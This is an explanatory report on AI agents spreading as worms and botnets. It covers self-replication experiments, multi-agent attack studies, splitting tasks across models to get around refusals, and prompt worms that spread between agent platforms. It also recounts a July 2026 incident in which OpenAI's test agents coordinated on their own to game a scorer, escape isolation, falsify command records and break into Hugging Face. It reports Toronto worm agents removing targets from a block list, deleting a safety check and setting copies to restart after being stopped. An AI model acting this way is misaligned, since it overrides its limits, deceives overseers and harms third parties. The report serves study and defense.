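The projection of 13,000 copies assumes that each copy is as capable as Claude, but the copies in the experiment ran Qwen. Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Claude installed, succeeded at most 19% of the time, which would give a total of only about 16 copies (1.19¹⁶). With Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, the total would be about 100. Reaching 13,000 would therefore require either an open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6 at this task, or copies that can keep using Claude without Anthropic noticing.

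Better open-weight models could close this gap, since a modest rise in the success rate has a very large effect after 16 rounds. Palisade calls the 13,000 figure an upper limit because its agents knew which machines to attack and those machines had weak defences.

### A worm on a simulated company network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), by a group led from the University of Toronto, reports an experiment with a more realistic network and a slower attacker. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. Each had at least one weakness of a kind common in real companies. The worm started on one machine with no knowledge of the others and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

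Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. This worm examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU, and an elaborate harness compensated for many of the small model's weaknesses. The harness split each attack into phases, and in each phase it called the model separately to make a plan, check it against earlier failures, choose an action and summarise the result. Ready-made tools did most of the copying, because the model made too many mistakes when it wrote the copying commands itself. Guan and colleagues left many details out of the paper to avoid helping criminals.

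The copies also worked as a swarm. They reserved targets so that no two would attack the same machine, and they shared any passwords they found.

| Stage reached | Average number of hosts | Share of all 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper gives the second stage as "73.8% of the network". That figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of hosts whose weakness the worm had identified. The share of the whole network is 70%. Goldman (2026) used the higher figure in the news article *A new AI-powered computer worm*, writing that the worm had exploited "nearly three-quarters" of the network. The difference is small and does not change the result.

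The worm gained administrator control in only 44% of its attempts. Most failures happened because the model chose a suitable attack but made errors in the code. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on the easiest host and in one of 54 on the hardest. A failed attempt did little to hold back the worm, because another copy could try the same host later and might take a different approach. This is the advantage of parallel search described in the threat models, and it let the worm take over most of the network even though most of its attempts failed.

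Three hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When the harness supplied published information about these flaws, the worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners therefore cannot assume that a model with old training data is unable to exploit new flaws.

#### Two tiers of machines

Few machines can run a capable model, so Guan and colleagues divided the worm's work between two tiers. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there to do the reasoning. On weaker machines it installs only the harness, which sends queries to a GPU machine and carries out the responses. The worm can then use a printer to attack the machines around it. The four small devices on the network were no harder to capture than the rest, and the worm succeeded in 50 of 91 attempts on them.

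N in the spread equation therefore includes the cameras and routers again. The captured GPUs instead limit how much reasoning the copies can do in total.

However, the researchers tested the two tiers separately. They had too few GPUs to put real ones into 15 copies of the network at once, so in the main runs they hosted the model on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network. Capturing a machine labelled as a GPU host led to further copies but added no computing power. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm received administrator access at the start and had to install the model and a working copy of itself that used it. It succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% for a copy that did not need its own model. In no run did the worm spread for a week while running its model only on captured GPUs.

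This leaves two of the larger claims about the worm partly untested. Guan and colleagues write that each new infection costs the attacker nothing because the victims provide the compute, but in the main runs the laboratory provided it. They also write that the worm has no single point of failure. But every copy in those runs sent its queries back through earlier copies to the first machine, so shutting that machine down would presumably have cut off all the copies.

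The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. At first, the number of infected hosts grew in roughly a straight line, whereas the spread equation predicts doubling. One possible reason is that more copies had to share a fixed pool of GPUs as the worm spread. If so, a real worm of this kind could speed up only by capturing more GPUs, and a shortage of them would slow it down even on a network full of vulnerable devices.

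#### Behaviour that nobody had asked for

Some copies did things outside their instructions. The worm's code contained a list of addresses it must not attack, and several times an agent removed a machine from the list so that it could attack it. When a safety check wrongly stopped new copies from starting, agents found and deleted the check. Two other agents set a copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it. The actual containment held because the researchers had placed it outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it.

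In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, passed them to its other copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network a second time. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their averages, but it is still the clearest laboratory example of why botnets are hard to remove, since a single missed copy can reinfect the network.

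### From the laboratory to real networks

The researchers made every target in these experiments vulnerable. On a real network, most of the machines an agent tries will be secure or will lack a suitable GPU. Suppose an agent spreads at the simulator's pace of 19 infections a day, and owners take ten days on average to clean a machine. Ten days is the median time that companies needed to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report that Air and colleagues cite. The outbreak can then grow even if most attempts fail, but if fewer than one in 190 attempts is on a suitable machine, β falls below γ and the outbreak dies out. A quick scan could rule out many machines in seconds, so real agents might still spread when a much smaller share of machines is suitable, though none of the experiments measured this.

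The number of GPU machines that an agent could reach and break into is also unknown. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and most of them can hold the worm's model. At the simulator's pace, the copies would outnumber all of these GPUs in less than 22 hours, so the assumption of unlimited targets could not hold for longer than that. Most of those GPUs presumably sit in professionally run data centres, often behind several layers of protection. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. Five of the 33 hosts on the Toronto network counted as GPU machines, a higher share than most ordinary offices would have.

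Nobody was defending these networks either. The Toronto network had no software to detect intruders, and every machine could reach every other. A defender could have noticed the transfer of Qwen3.5-122B's weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes, or the heavy load that running them puts on a GPU. Companies that work with AI move files this large every day, though, so the same activity might not stand out where GPUs are most common. The Toronto worm also did not try to hide, because its designers chose not to give it that ability. A criminal's worm would face more defenses, but it would also be harder to detect.

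In the main tests of copying, researchers told the agents to copy themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether agents would do so on their own initiative. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a system for starting new machines. A criminal's worm wouldn't have to copy itself spontaneously, since the criminal can tell it to spread.

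Outside specialists mostly reacted calmly to the Palisade study. In The Slop's *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert, said he would not lose any sleep over the paper. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI getting out of control.

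Their objection is strongest against an agent that escapes and fills the internet with copies of itself, which would need large numbers of poorly defended GPU machines. It is weaker against the Toronto design, in which a few GPU machines can serve many weaker ones. A criminal could also skip the hardest step by running the model on rented servers and using the agents only to break in. In the experiments, even the models that rarely produced a working copy usually gained control of the target, which suggests that this approach would work better today than full self-replication.

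## Laboratory experiments on agents that work together or mislead one another

The copies of the Toronto worm divided targets among themselves and shared the passwords they found. But there were many copies, and the extra attempts would have helped even without cooperation. To separate the effect of cooperation from that of numbers, researchers have to compare a team with agents that spend the same amount but do not communicate. Few studies of cyberattacks do this, and the better-controlled ones find little benefit from cooperation itself. Communication is also risky for agents, because one that acts on its peers' messages can repeat their mistakes or follow a stranger's instructions.

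### Teams and single agents in attack tests

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early evidence that teams of agents outperform single agents. A zero-day is a flaw that the people running the software do not know about. The researchers tested GPT-4 agents on 14 web software flaws that became public after the model's training ended. One agent explored the website and made a plan, a manager decided which specialist to call, and six specialists carried out the attacks. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. A single GPT-4 agent exploited half as many flaws within five attempts, and its individual attempts succeeded about a quarter as often. The test included only 14 flaws, so the gap over five attempts was about three flaws.

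Each attempt by the team also included many smaller attempts. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the manager called three specialists three times each, and one specialist found its flaw only on the third call. The average run cost $4.39, or $24.40 per success, but they don't report the cost for the single agent under the same conditions. Removing either the specialists or the documents about attack techniques cut the success rate of individual attempts by about half, and a single agent could read the same documents.

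*AutoPentest* (2025) questions the "zero-day" label because, it says, the agents' prompts included the official description of each flaw. Zhu and colleagues say their agents worked without that description. *AutoPentest* also cites different figures (15 flaws and a 53% success rate), so it may be referring to another version of the work.

David and Gervais (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They built 20 small programs, each with one flaw, and tested five ways of organising agents on them. Each design ran on every program with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight Kimi K2), once with the source code and once without, for a total of 120 runs per design. A run counted as a success only if a separate checking program confirmed the attack. The cost per run in the table is calculated from the other two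 columns.

| Design | Confirmed flaws | Cost per confirmed flaw | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | $0.03 |
| Three agents that never communicate | 64.2% | $0.143 | $0.09 |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.212 | $0.10 |
| A planner that directs specialists | 36.7% | $0.115 | $0.04 |
| A planner with a second, parallel branch | 51.7% | $0.155 | $0.08 |

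The most successful design in effect ran the single agent three times and kept the best result. It cost about three times as much per run, so its advantage came from extra attempts. If every target were equally hard, three independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.492³). The design succeeded only 64.2% of the time, which suggests that the three agents tended to fail on the same targets, as copies of one model probably would.

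The voting team cost slightly more than the three silent agents and did 18 points worse. This does not prove that communication hurts performance, because the voting team tested at most two suspected flaws per run, while each silent agent worked through its own list. A better-designed team might have used the money well. The targets were also only 15 to 44 lines of code, so the agents had little work to divide.

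A larger practice network gave a similar result. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack 15 machines that held 27 "flags", pieces of text that prove an intruder got in. They tried a single agent, several agents working separately, and a team with a shared message channel, each for about eight hours. The best run of each kind captured 14 valid flags. The groups presumably cost more to run than the single agent, and so captured fewer flags for the money, but there were too few runs to rule out a modest benefit from using several agents. Changing the model seemed to matter more. A single agent using the older Opus 4.5 had captured eight flags, though technical faults cut most of those runs short.

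The team had reported 19 flags, but the researchers rejected five because an agent had looked up published solutions. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) found the same problem in other automated attack systems, which sometimes guessed an answer or took an invalid route and then reported success. Success rates based on an agent's own reports are therefore probably too high.

*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) reports the opposite result. On 25 tasks from a 2021 hacking competition, a team of GPT-5 agents succeeded in about 45% of runs and a single GPT-5 agent in about 10%. However, the team ran its own commands, while a person had to type in the single agent's commands and return the results. The single agent's average times on the tasks ranged from 46 to 65 minutes, with a one-hour limit, so it may often have run out of time. The team also kept notes from one run to the next. On tasks that involved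 working out what a compiled program does, it solved almost none in its first run, no better than the single agent, and about 80% in its fifth. Much of the team's advantage on those tasks may therefore have come from its notes, which a single agent could also keep.

### More compute or better cooperation

The same confusion affects research on teams outside security. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects with a simple identity:

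team − single = (team − f) + (f − single)

"Team" and "single" are the success rates of the team and of one agent working once, and f is the best rate achievable on the team's budget without any communication. The first bracket is the effect of cooperation, and the second is the effect of the larger budget. In one study that the paper re-examines, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time, and five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among the five copies before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The vote needed a smaller budget than the debate, so f is at least 74.7%, and the effect of cooperation was a loss of about three points.

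Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, likewise attribute many reported gains to computation that earlier studies had not counted. The extra computation can be large. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites a figure from Anthropic, whose team of agents used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent.

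Cooperation can still help, especially when agents have different information. An agent that finds a password on one machine can help another that is stuck elsewhere, which is why the Toronto copies shared their passwords. If all the agents read the same material, their messages cannot add information, although discussion may help them use what they have. Teams can also divide up material too long for one model to handle, but this benefit seems to be shrinking. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated attack systems, found that single agents could beat most teams in hacking competitions, and that stronger models had eased the memory limits that teams were meant to overcome.

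So an attacker with a fixed budget would often do about as well with separate copies of a good agent as with an organised team. This agrees with Anthropic's comparison of swarms and individual agents, which Anderson reports. In most of these tests, a defender would have hindered the attacker only slightly by blocking the agents' messages to one another, and more by reducing the number of attempts the attacker could make.

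### Combinations of individually safe models

Splitting a harmful task between models can succeed where extra attempts cannot, such as when a model always refuses the whole task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes the experiment behind the 43% success rate mentioned among the threat models. The researchers tried to produce working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw, using 300 combinations of program and flaw. A leading model wrote a secure program, and a weaker one then added the flaw. The weaker models were ordinary chat models that anyone could download, and most rarely refused.

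As a control, the researchers also had each model do both steps by itself, to test whether the gain came from combining two models or just from dividing the task.

| Weaker model | Alone, in one request | Alone, with the task divided | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

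Dividing the task without a second model did almost nothing. Claude 3 Opus scored zero by itself either way, and the two Mistral models got worse. The gain from using two models depended heavily on the pair. Llama 2 70B improved the most, but Mixtral gained only six points, and neither Mistral model was safe to begin with. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the results because having security experts check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much.

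*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) developed the method with newer models and found that accuracy rose as the attacker divided the task into more parts. But when the stronger model would answer directly, dividing the task made the results worse. The method gets around refusals without making the models more capable, so an attacker with a capable open-weight model that rarely refuses has little reason to use it.

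Later work has moved from testing single answers to testing agents that act. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) provides 253 harmful tasks for testing agents, each divided into steps that are meant to look harmless. Another model divided the tasks automatically, so an attacker would not need the skill to do it by hand.

### From shared mistakes to prompt worms

Agents that read one another's work can mislead one another without any attacker. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two rates. In each round of discussion, a share *a* of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and a share *b* of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The group then drifts towards an accuracy of

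p* = a / (a + b)

Suppose that a is 30% and b is 20%, so p* is 60%. A group that starts at 70% accuracy falls to 65% after one round and continues towards 60%. A group that starts at 40% improves. If the two rates stay constant, which they may not in practice, discussion therefore helps groups that start below 60% and harms those that start above it.

A prompt worm deliberately exploits the same openness. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated an early example, Morris II, in which an email could make an AI email assistant copy the email's instructions into its own messages. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the experiment used simplified assistants, and each infection ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the harmful email as background for its replies.

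In the same year, Gu and colleagues simulated much larger populations, of up to a million agents, in *Agent Smith*. If every exposure leads to infection and no agent recovers, their equation, given with the threat models, implies that a fault starting in one agent reaches half of a million agents in about 28 rounds (2 ln 10⁶ ≈ 27.6). A round is one conversation, so the time this takes depends on how often agents talk. If agents recover fast enough, the outbreak ends.

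#### Worms among real agent programs

Zhang and colleagues moved from simplified assistants to the free harness OpenClaw, running unmodified copies on a closed test system with five different models. A trial succeeded only if the target agent stored the instruction, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and later passed the instruction on during ordinary work. The infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade the target, with up to eight turns of conversation in each.

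The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Its success rate ranged from 40% when the target used Kimi-K2.5 to 84% when it used Minimax-M2.5. The rates were lower with a single attempt, ranging from 22% to 62%. In 90 further trials, no agent removed the stored instruction unprompted, and it was still there after five restarts. An adapted version of the worm also worked in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separate program with extra security checks.

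The researchers then followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. When each agent passed on a fixed file or a link to one, the chains averaged 4.1 to 4.8 hops. When each agent had to write the instruction out again, they averaged three. Unlike ordinary malicious software, the worm weakened as it spread, because the agents reworded the instruction slightly each time and it became vaguer and less commanding until the next agent ignored it.

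Running an agent's tools in a sealed container stopped the worm completely, because the agent could no longer store the instruction permanently. Blocking the commands that the attacker's task required stopped the task, but agents still passed on the instruction in 70% of trials, down from 76%. An outbreak could be harder to notice when agents spread the worm without carrying out the task.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how such a worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number the project reported in April 2026. They assumed that each agent meets five others in every cycle of interaction. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, at least 95% of agents end up infected, whichever of the five models they run. With the most compliant model, this takes seven or eight cycles. If owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the infected share settles between 37% and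 58%. At that cleaning rate, the worm dies out if each agent meets only one other per cycle. Because the number of contacts is assumed and a cycle has no fixed length, the projection cannot predict how fast a real outbreak would spread. It also assumes that all owners use the vulnerable default settings.

#### Spread between different platforms

A worm that works on one program might fail on another. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested this on three agent platforms, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. On each platform, one message from an account without special permissions started a chain of three hops. Another three-hop chain crossed from one platform to another through a shared messaging service, without any change to the instruction. No person did anything after the first message.

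Many agents wake at set intervals to check for work, and the worm spread when they did, so the interval limits its speed. Zha and Wang infer that a worm could take over a whole group within minutes if its agents wake often, but they give no measured times. They also report that the chains worked, but give no success rate for each platform. The experiment therefore shows that the platforms have no natural barrier between them, but gives little indication of how often a chain would fail. Switching off an agent's messaging stopped it from spreading the worm. When the researchers instead prevented an agent from writing files, the worm still spread but did not last.

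In one test, an infected agent that could only handle files and send messages got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's actions. An owner who protects only the powerful agents may therefore leave the system open to attack.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) uses a calculation to show how such mixed groups can keep an outbreak going. Suppose, as an invented example, that each infected agent infects 0.6 others in its own group and 0.5 in a second group, and that the reverse holds for agents in the second group. Neither group could sustain the worm alone, because 0.6 is less than one, but together they can, because each infection leads to 1.1 new ones. In Matsuoka's example the combined figure is 1.092, so the number of new infections doubles about every eight generations. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store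 reduces the figure to 0.381, and the outbreak ends. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, so they don't show whether real agent networks are above or below the threshold.

### Why a prompt worm needs no stolen chips

In the OpenClaw and cross-platform experiments, the attacker supplied only text. The target's owner had already installed the agent, connected it to a model and agreed to pay for its use. When the agent reads the harmful instruction, carries it out and passes it on, the computing runs on the owner's hardware or through the owner's account with an AI company. Each new victim therefore adds its own model to the swarm. A worm that copies model weights, by contrast, has to move a very large file and find a GPU that can run the model.

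The attack costs the attacker about as much as sending a message. One task that Zhang and colleagues tested only wasted the victims' computing power and tokens, which the victims' owners would have paid for. Rules on who may buy chips would not affect the attacker, who needs no chips. Customer checks would identify the victims, who are genuine customers.

A prompt worm can also reach only agents that read messages from outside, and 40,000 OpenClaw agents are far fewer than the 600,000 devices Mirai reached. The companies that host the models process every infected message, so they could detect the worm or train their models to resist it. The gap between 40% and 84% suggests that the choice of model can already make a large difference.

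A prompt worm could also create a full botnet. In another task, infected agents fetched further orders from an address that the attacker controlled, and 57% of those trials succeeded. The attacker could then change the orders without reinfecting the agents, whose owners had not agreed to this use.

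## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it or to work together, and OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the rest. The agents built their own communication channel, unlike those in the experiments on teams and prompt worms, where researchers arranged the communication. Investigators later obtained most of what the agents wrote.

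Two accounts appeared on August 26, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents a study of the agents for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, with help from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. The claims in both accounts about the agents' beliefs and motives are based on the models' chain of thought, the text they produced as they reasoned.

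### A test that some agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a flag as proof of the break-in. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

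Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%, while OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. The figures may differ because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag another way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

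Within hours, agents worked out how the test generated its flags and could then produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face because they could have passed by submitting a flag they had generated.

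### The sequence of events

The agents communicated through an internal store of software packages, which they all used to install programs. Agents in earlier training runs had been leaving notes for one another there since May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. It then resumed testing before the people leading its response understood what the notes were for.

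| Date (UTC) | Main events |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet. In the evening, an agent with an impossible task posts a request for help and so starts the main message board. |
| July 9 | Agents take over a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, and use it as a base. |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shares them. |
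| July 11 | In the early morning, an agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. In the afternoon, another runs its own commands there. |
| July 12 | Around 01:30, many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators. Others go on collecting passwords and private data. |
| July 13 | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face shuts them out. Agents gain administrator control of OpenAI's package store. |

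Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Until July 11, most of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. After the first success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, or roughly 700 agents in total.

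According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's "workers", the isolated server environments that process uploaded datasets. Within 13 hours of gaining control of one worker, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private collections of source code.

Hugging Face could not tell who was behind the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an autonomous agent system that ran on an unknown model and left more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, a day after an alert about its own systems, which agents had by then also broken into.

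### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that started the board had little budget left. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent it a file of notes. The new agent became the main coordinator. It divided the problem of fooling the scorer into several lines of work, sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents and appointed some of them to manage others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

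However, other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, including the one that had first run commands on its servers. They assigned the rest to separate "lanes", and no single agent ever controlled the whole group.

The agents also invented rules as they worked. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO to stop a plan. One agent wanted to replace a shared file that belonged to a teammate who had stopped responding. It looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and went ahead only when nobody objected. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically, though one of them acted on a signature without checking it. Some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work.

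The controlled experiments on teams found little benefit from cooperation beyond that of extra attempts, but Wijk and colleagues think the board reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. In their best example, the scoring program ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and OpenAI had shut that agent down. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scoring program started. A lone agent could not have used this information because it would no longer have been running.

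This fits the earlier finding that cooperation helps most when agents have different information. But the study had no comparison group of isolated agents with the same budget. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Why some agents risked their own task

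Many of the experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. In one series, agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If that did not happen, they could not get the original back. In another, an agent tried to force its own environment to restart and sent no further messages. Other agents then posted warnings not to repeat the test.

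The volunteers often calculated that they had little to lose. Agents that had worked out a flag improperly called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen it, because they expected the scorer to find it in their records and fail them. Coordinators also had recruiters look for agents near the end of their budget. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated until others urged it to go ahead, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

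Recruiters could be insistent. One told a reluctant agent that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others and asked it to honour its commitment. But the agent that had proposed the reporting programs removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of what the others might learn.

Agents also often wrote about helping "peers" and "the collective", even when they expected nothing in return. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training. The company rewards some models for working together through an official tool, and it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had learned to collaborate through improvised channels. More serious forms of this improvised collaboration, such as passing data to other agents, became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Wijk and colleagues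 did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. OpenAI's summary gives more weight to the search for solutions.

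Few of the agents had a definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned only that old records might contain something new and that it had budget to spare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

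Agents also broke out of their isolated environments and altered some records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contain false results for some commands. The cases investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents aimed to deceive the automatic scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people.

### How the investigators worked

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for people to read in six days, so they had AI agents search the transcripts, label them and summarise the results, then checked samples by hand.

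The roughly 285 transcripts from the first visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board, so the main figures are probably close to complete. To test the final set, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them.

The investigators' interpretation of the agents' conduct is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that the description on a piece of malicious code was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

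OpenAI also chose the period under study, which ended on July 13, before the agents' deeper intrusion into its own systems. It could remove non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where noted. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or whether the agents had attacked other targets for other reasons. They relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for much of the technical detail of the break-in.

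### Related incidents

Outside researchers have since looked for other traces of OpenAI's agents, and their findings vary in certainty. OpenAI has confirmed one case. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company's agents were answering questions about Australia in an internal test and began to look for private data when public sources were not enough. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agents had broken into a website of the country's healthcare statistics agency and downloaded unpublished statistics but no patient data. OpenAI said the activity involved several Australian government websites.

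Transluce, an independent nonprofit AI safety organisation, linked OpenAI's agents to a similar attack on Data USA, a service that displays US government data. It also found that agents had probed a digital library at the University of New Mexico for security weaknesses after failing to download a file, but Deutscher writes that it is unclear whose agents these were.

Willison (2026) reported in September that researchers including Sydney Von Arx had discovered another message board, on a little-used German wiki for software developers. Willison dates the first posts to May 24 and counts about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. When a human moderator began to delete pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes these agents as "believed to be OpenAI's". A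 group of volunteers then searched for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases and found likely activity on at least 14 websites. Such matches are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own records would be.

*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) analysed the public traces in November 2026 for Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. It treats the activity as an unintended result of agents pursuing their goals under tight restrictions, not as a malicious intrusion. The agents left so many traces because they had to improvise with public websites, and criminals who build their own infrastructure would leave fewer. But Fetterman expects criminal swarms to share some of the agents' habits, which defenders could look for. These include bursts of activity separated by pauses for reasoning, and names that reveal how the agents have divided the work.

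### Whether the group was a botnet

The incident involved two networks: the agents, which ran on OpenAI's computers, and the Hugging Face workers that the agents took over. The five features of a botnet apply differently to each.

| Feature | The agents | The Hugging Face workers |
|---|---|---|
| Many nodes | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | 41 |
| A common direction | A shared aim and several coordinators, but no master | Orders from the agents |
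| Use of machines without consent | OpenAI ran the agents but had not agreed to this use | Hugging Face had agreed to nothing |
| Growth by recruitment | Agents from OpenAI's tests joined when they found the board | Agents added more workers by repeating the attack |
| Survival after the loss of parts | Partial | Ended when Hugging Face shut the agents out |

The workers were almost an ordinary botnet, though a tiny one. One agent wrote a small control program and installed it on workers, where it fetched orders every few seconds from a public page. Hugging Face also said the attacker's command and control could move itself between public services. The workers ran no language model, so this was a case of AI agents operating simple bots. There were 41 nodes, compared with more than three million devices in the botnets that governments disrupted in March 2026. Amodei's warning about the entire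 internet is therefore a very large extrapolation from this case.

The agents resembled hijacked agents, except that no outsider had hijacked them. They abandoned their assigned task after reading messages from other agents, much as the victims of a prompt worm do. They were not a botnet in the usual sense, because OpenAI had started them on its own computers. Only agents that OpenAI had launched could join, which limited the group's size. OpenAI describes no case in which an agent copied the model's weights to another machine.

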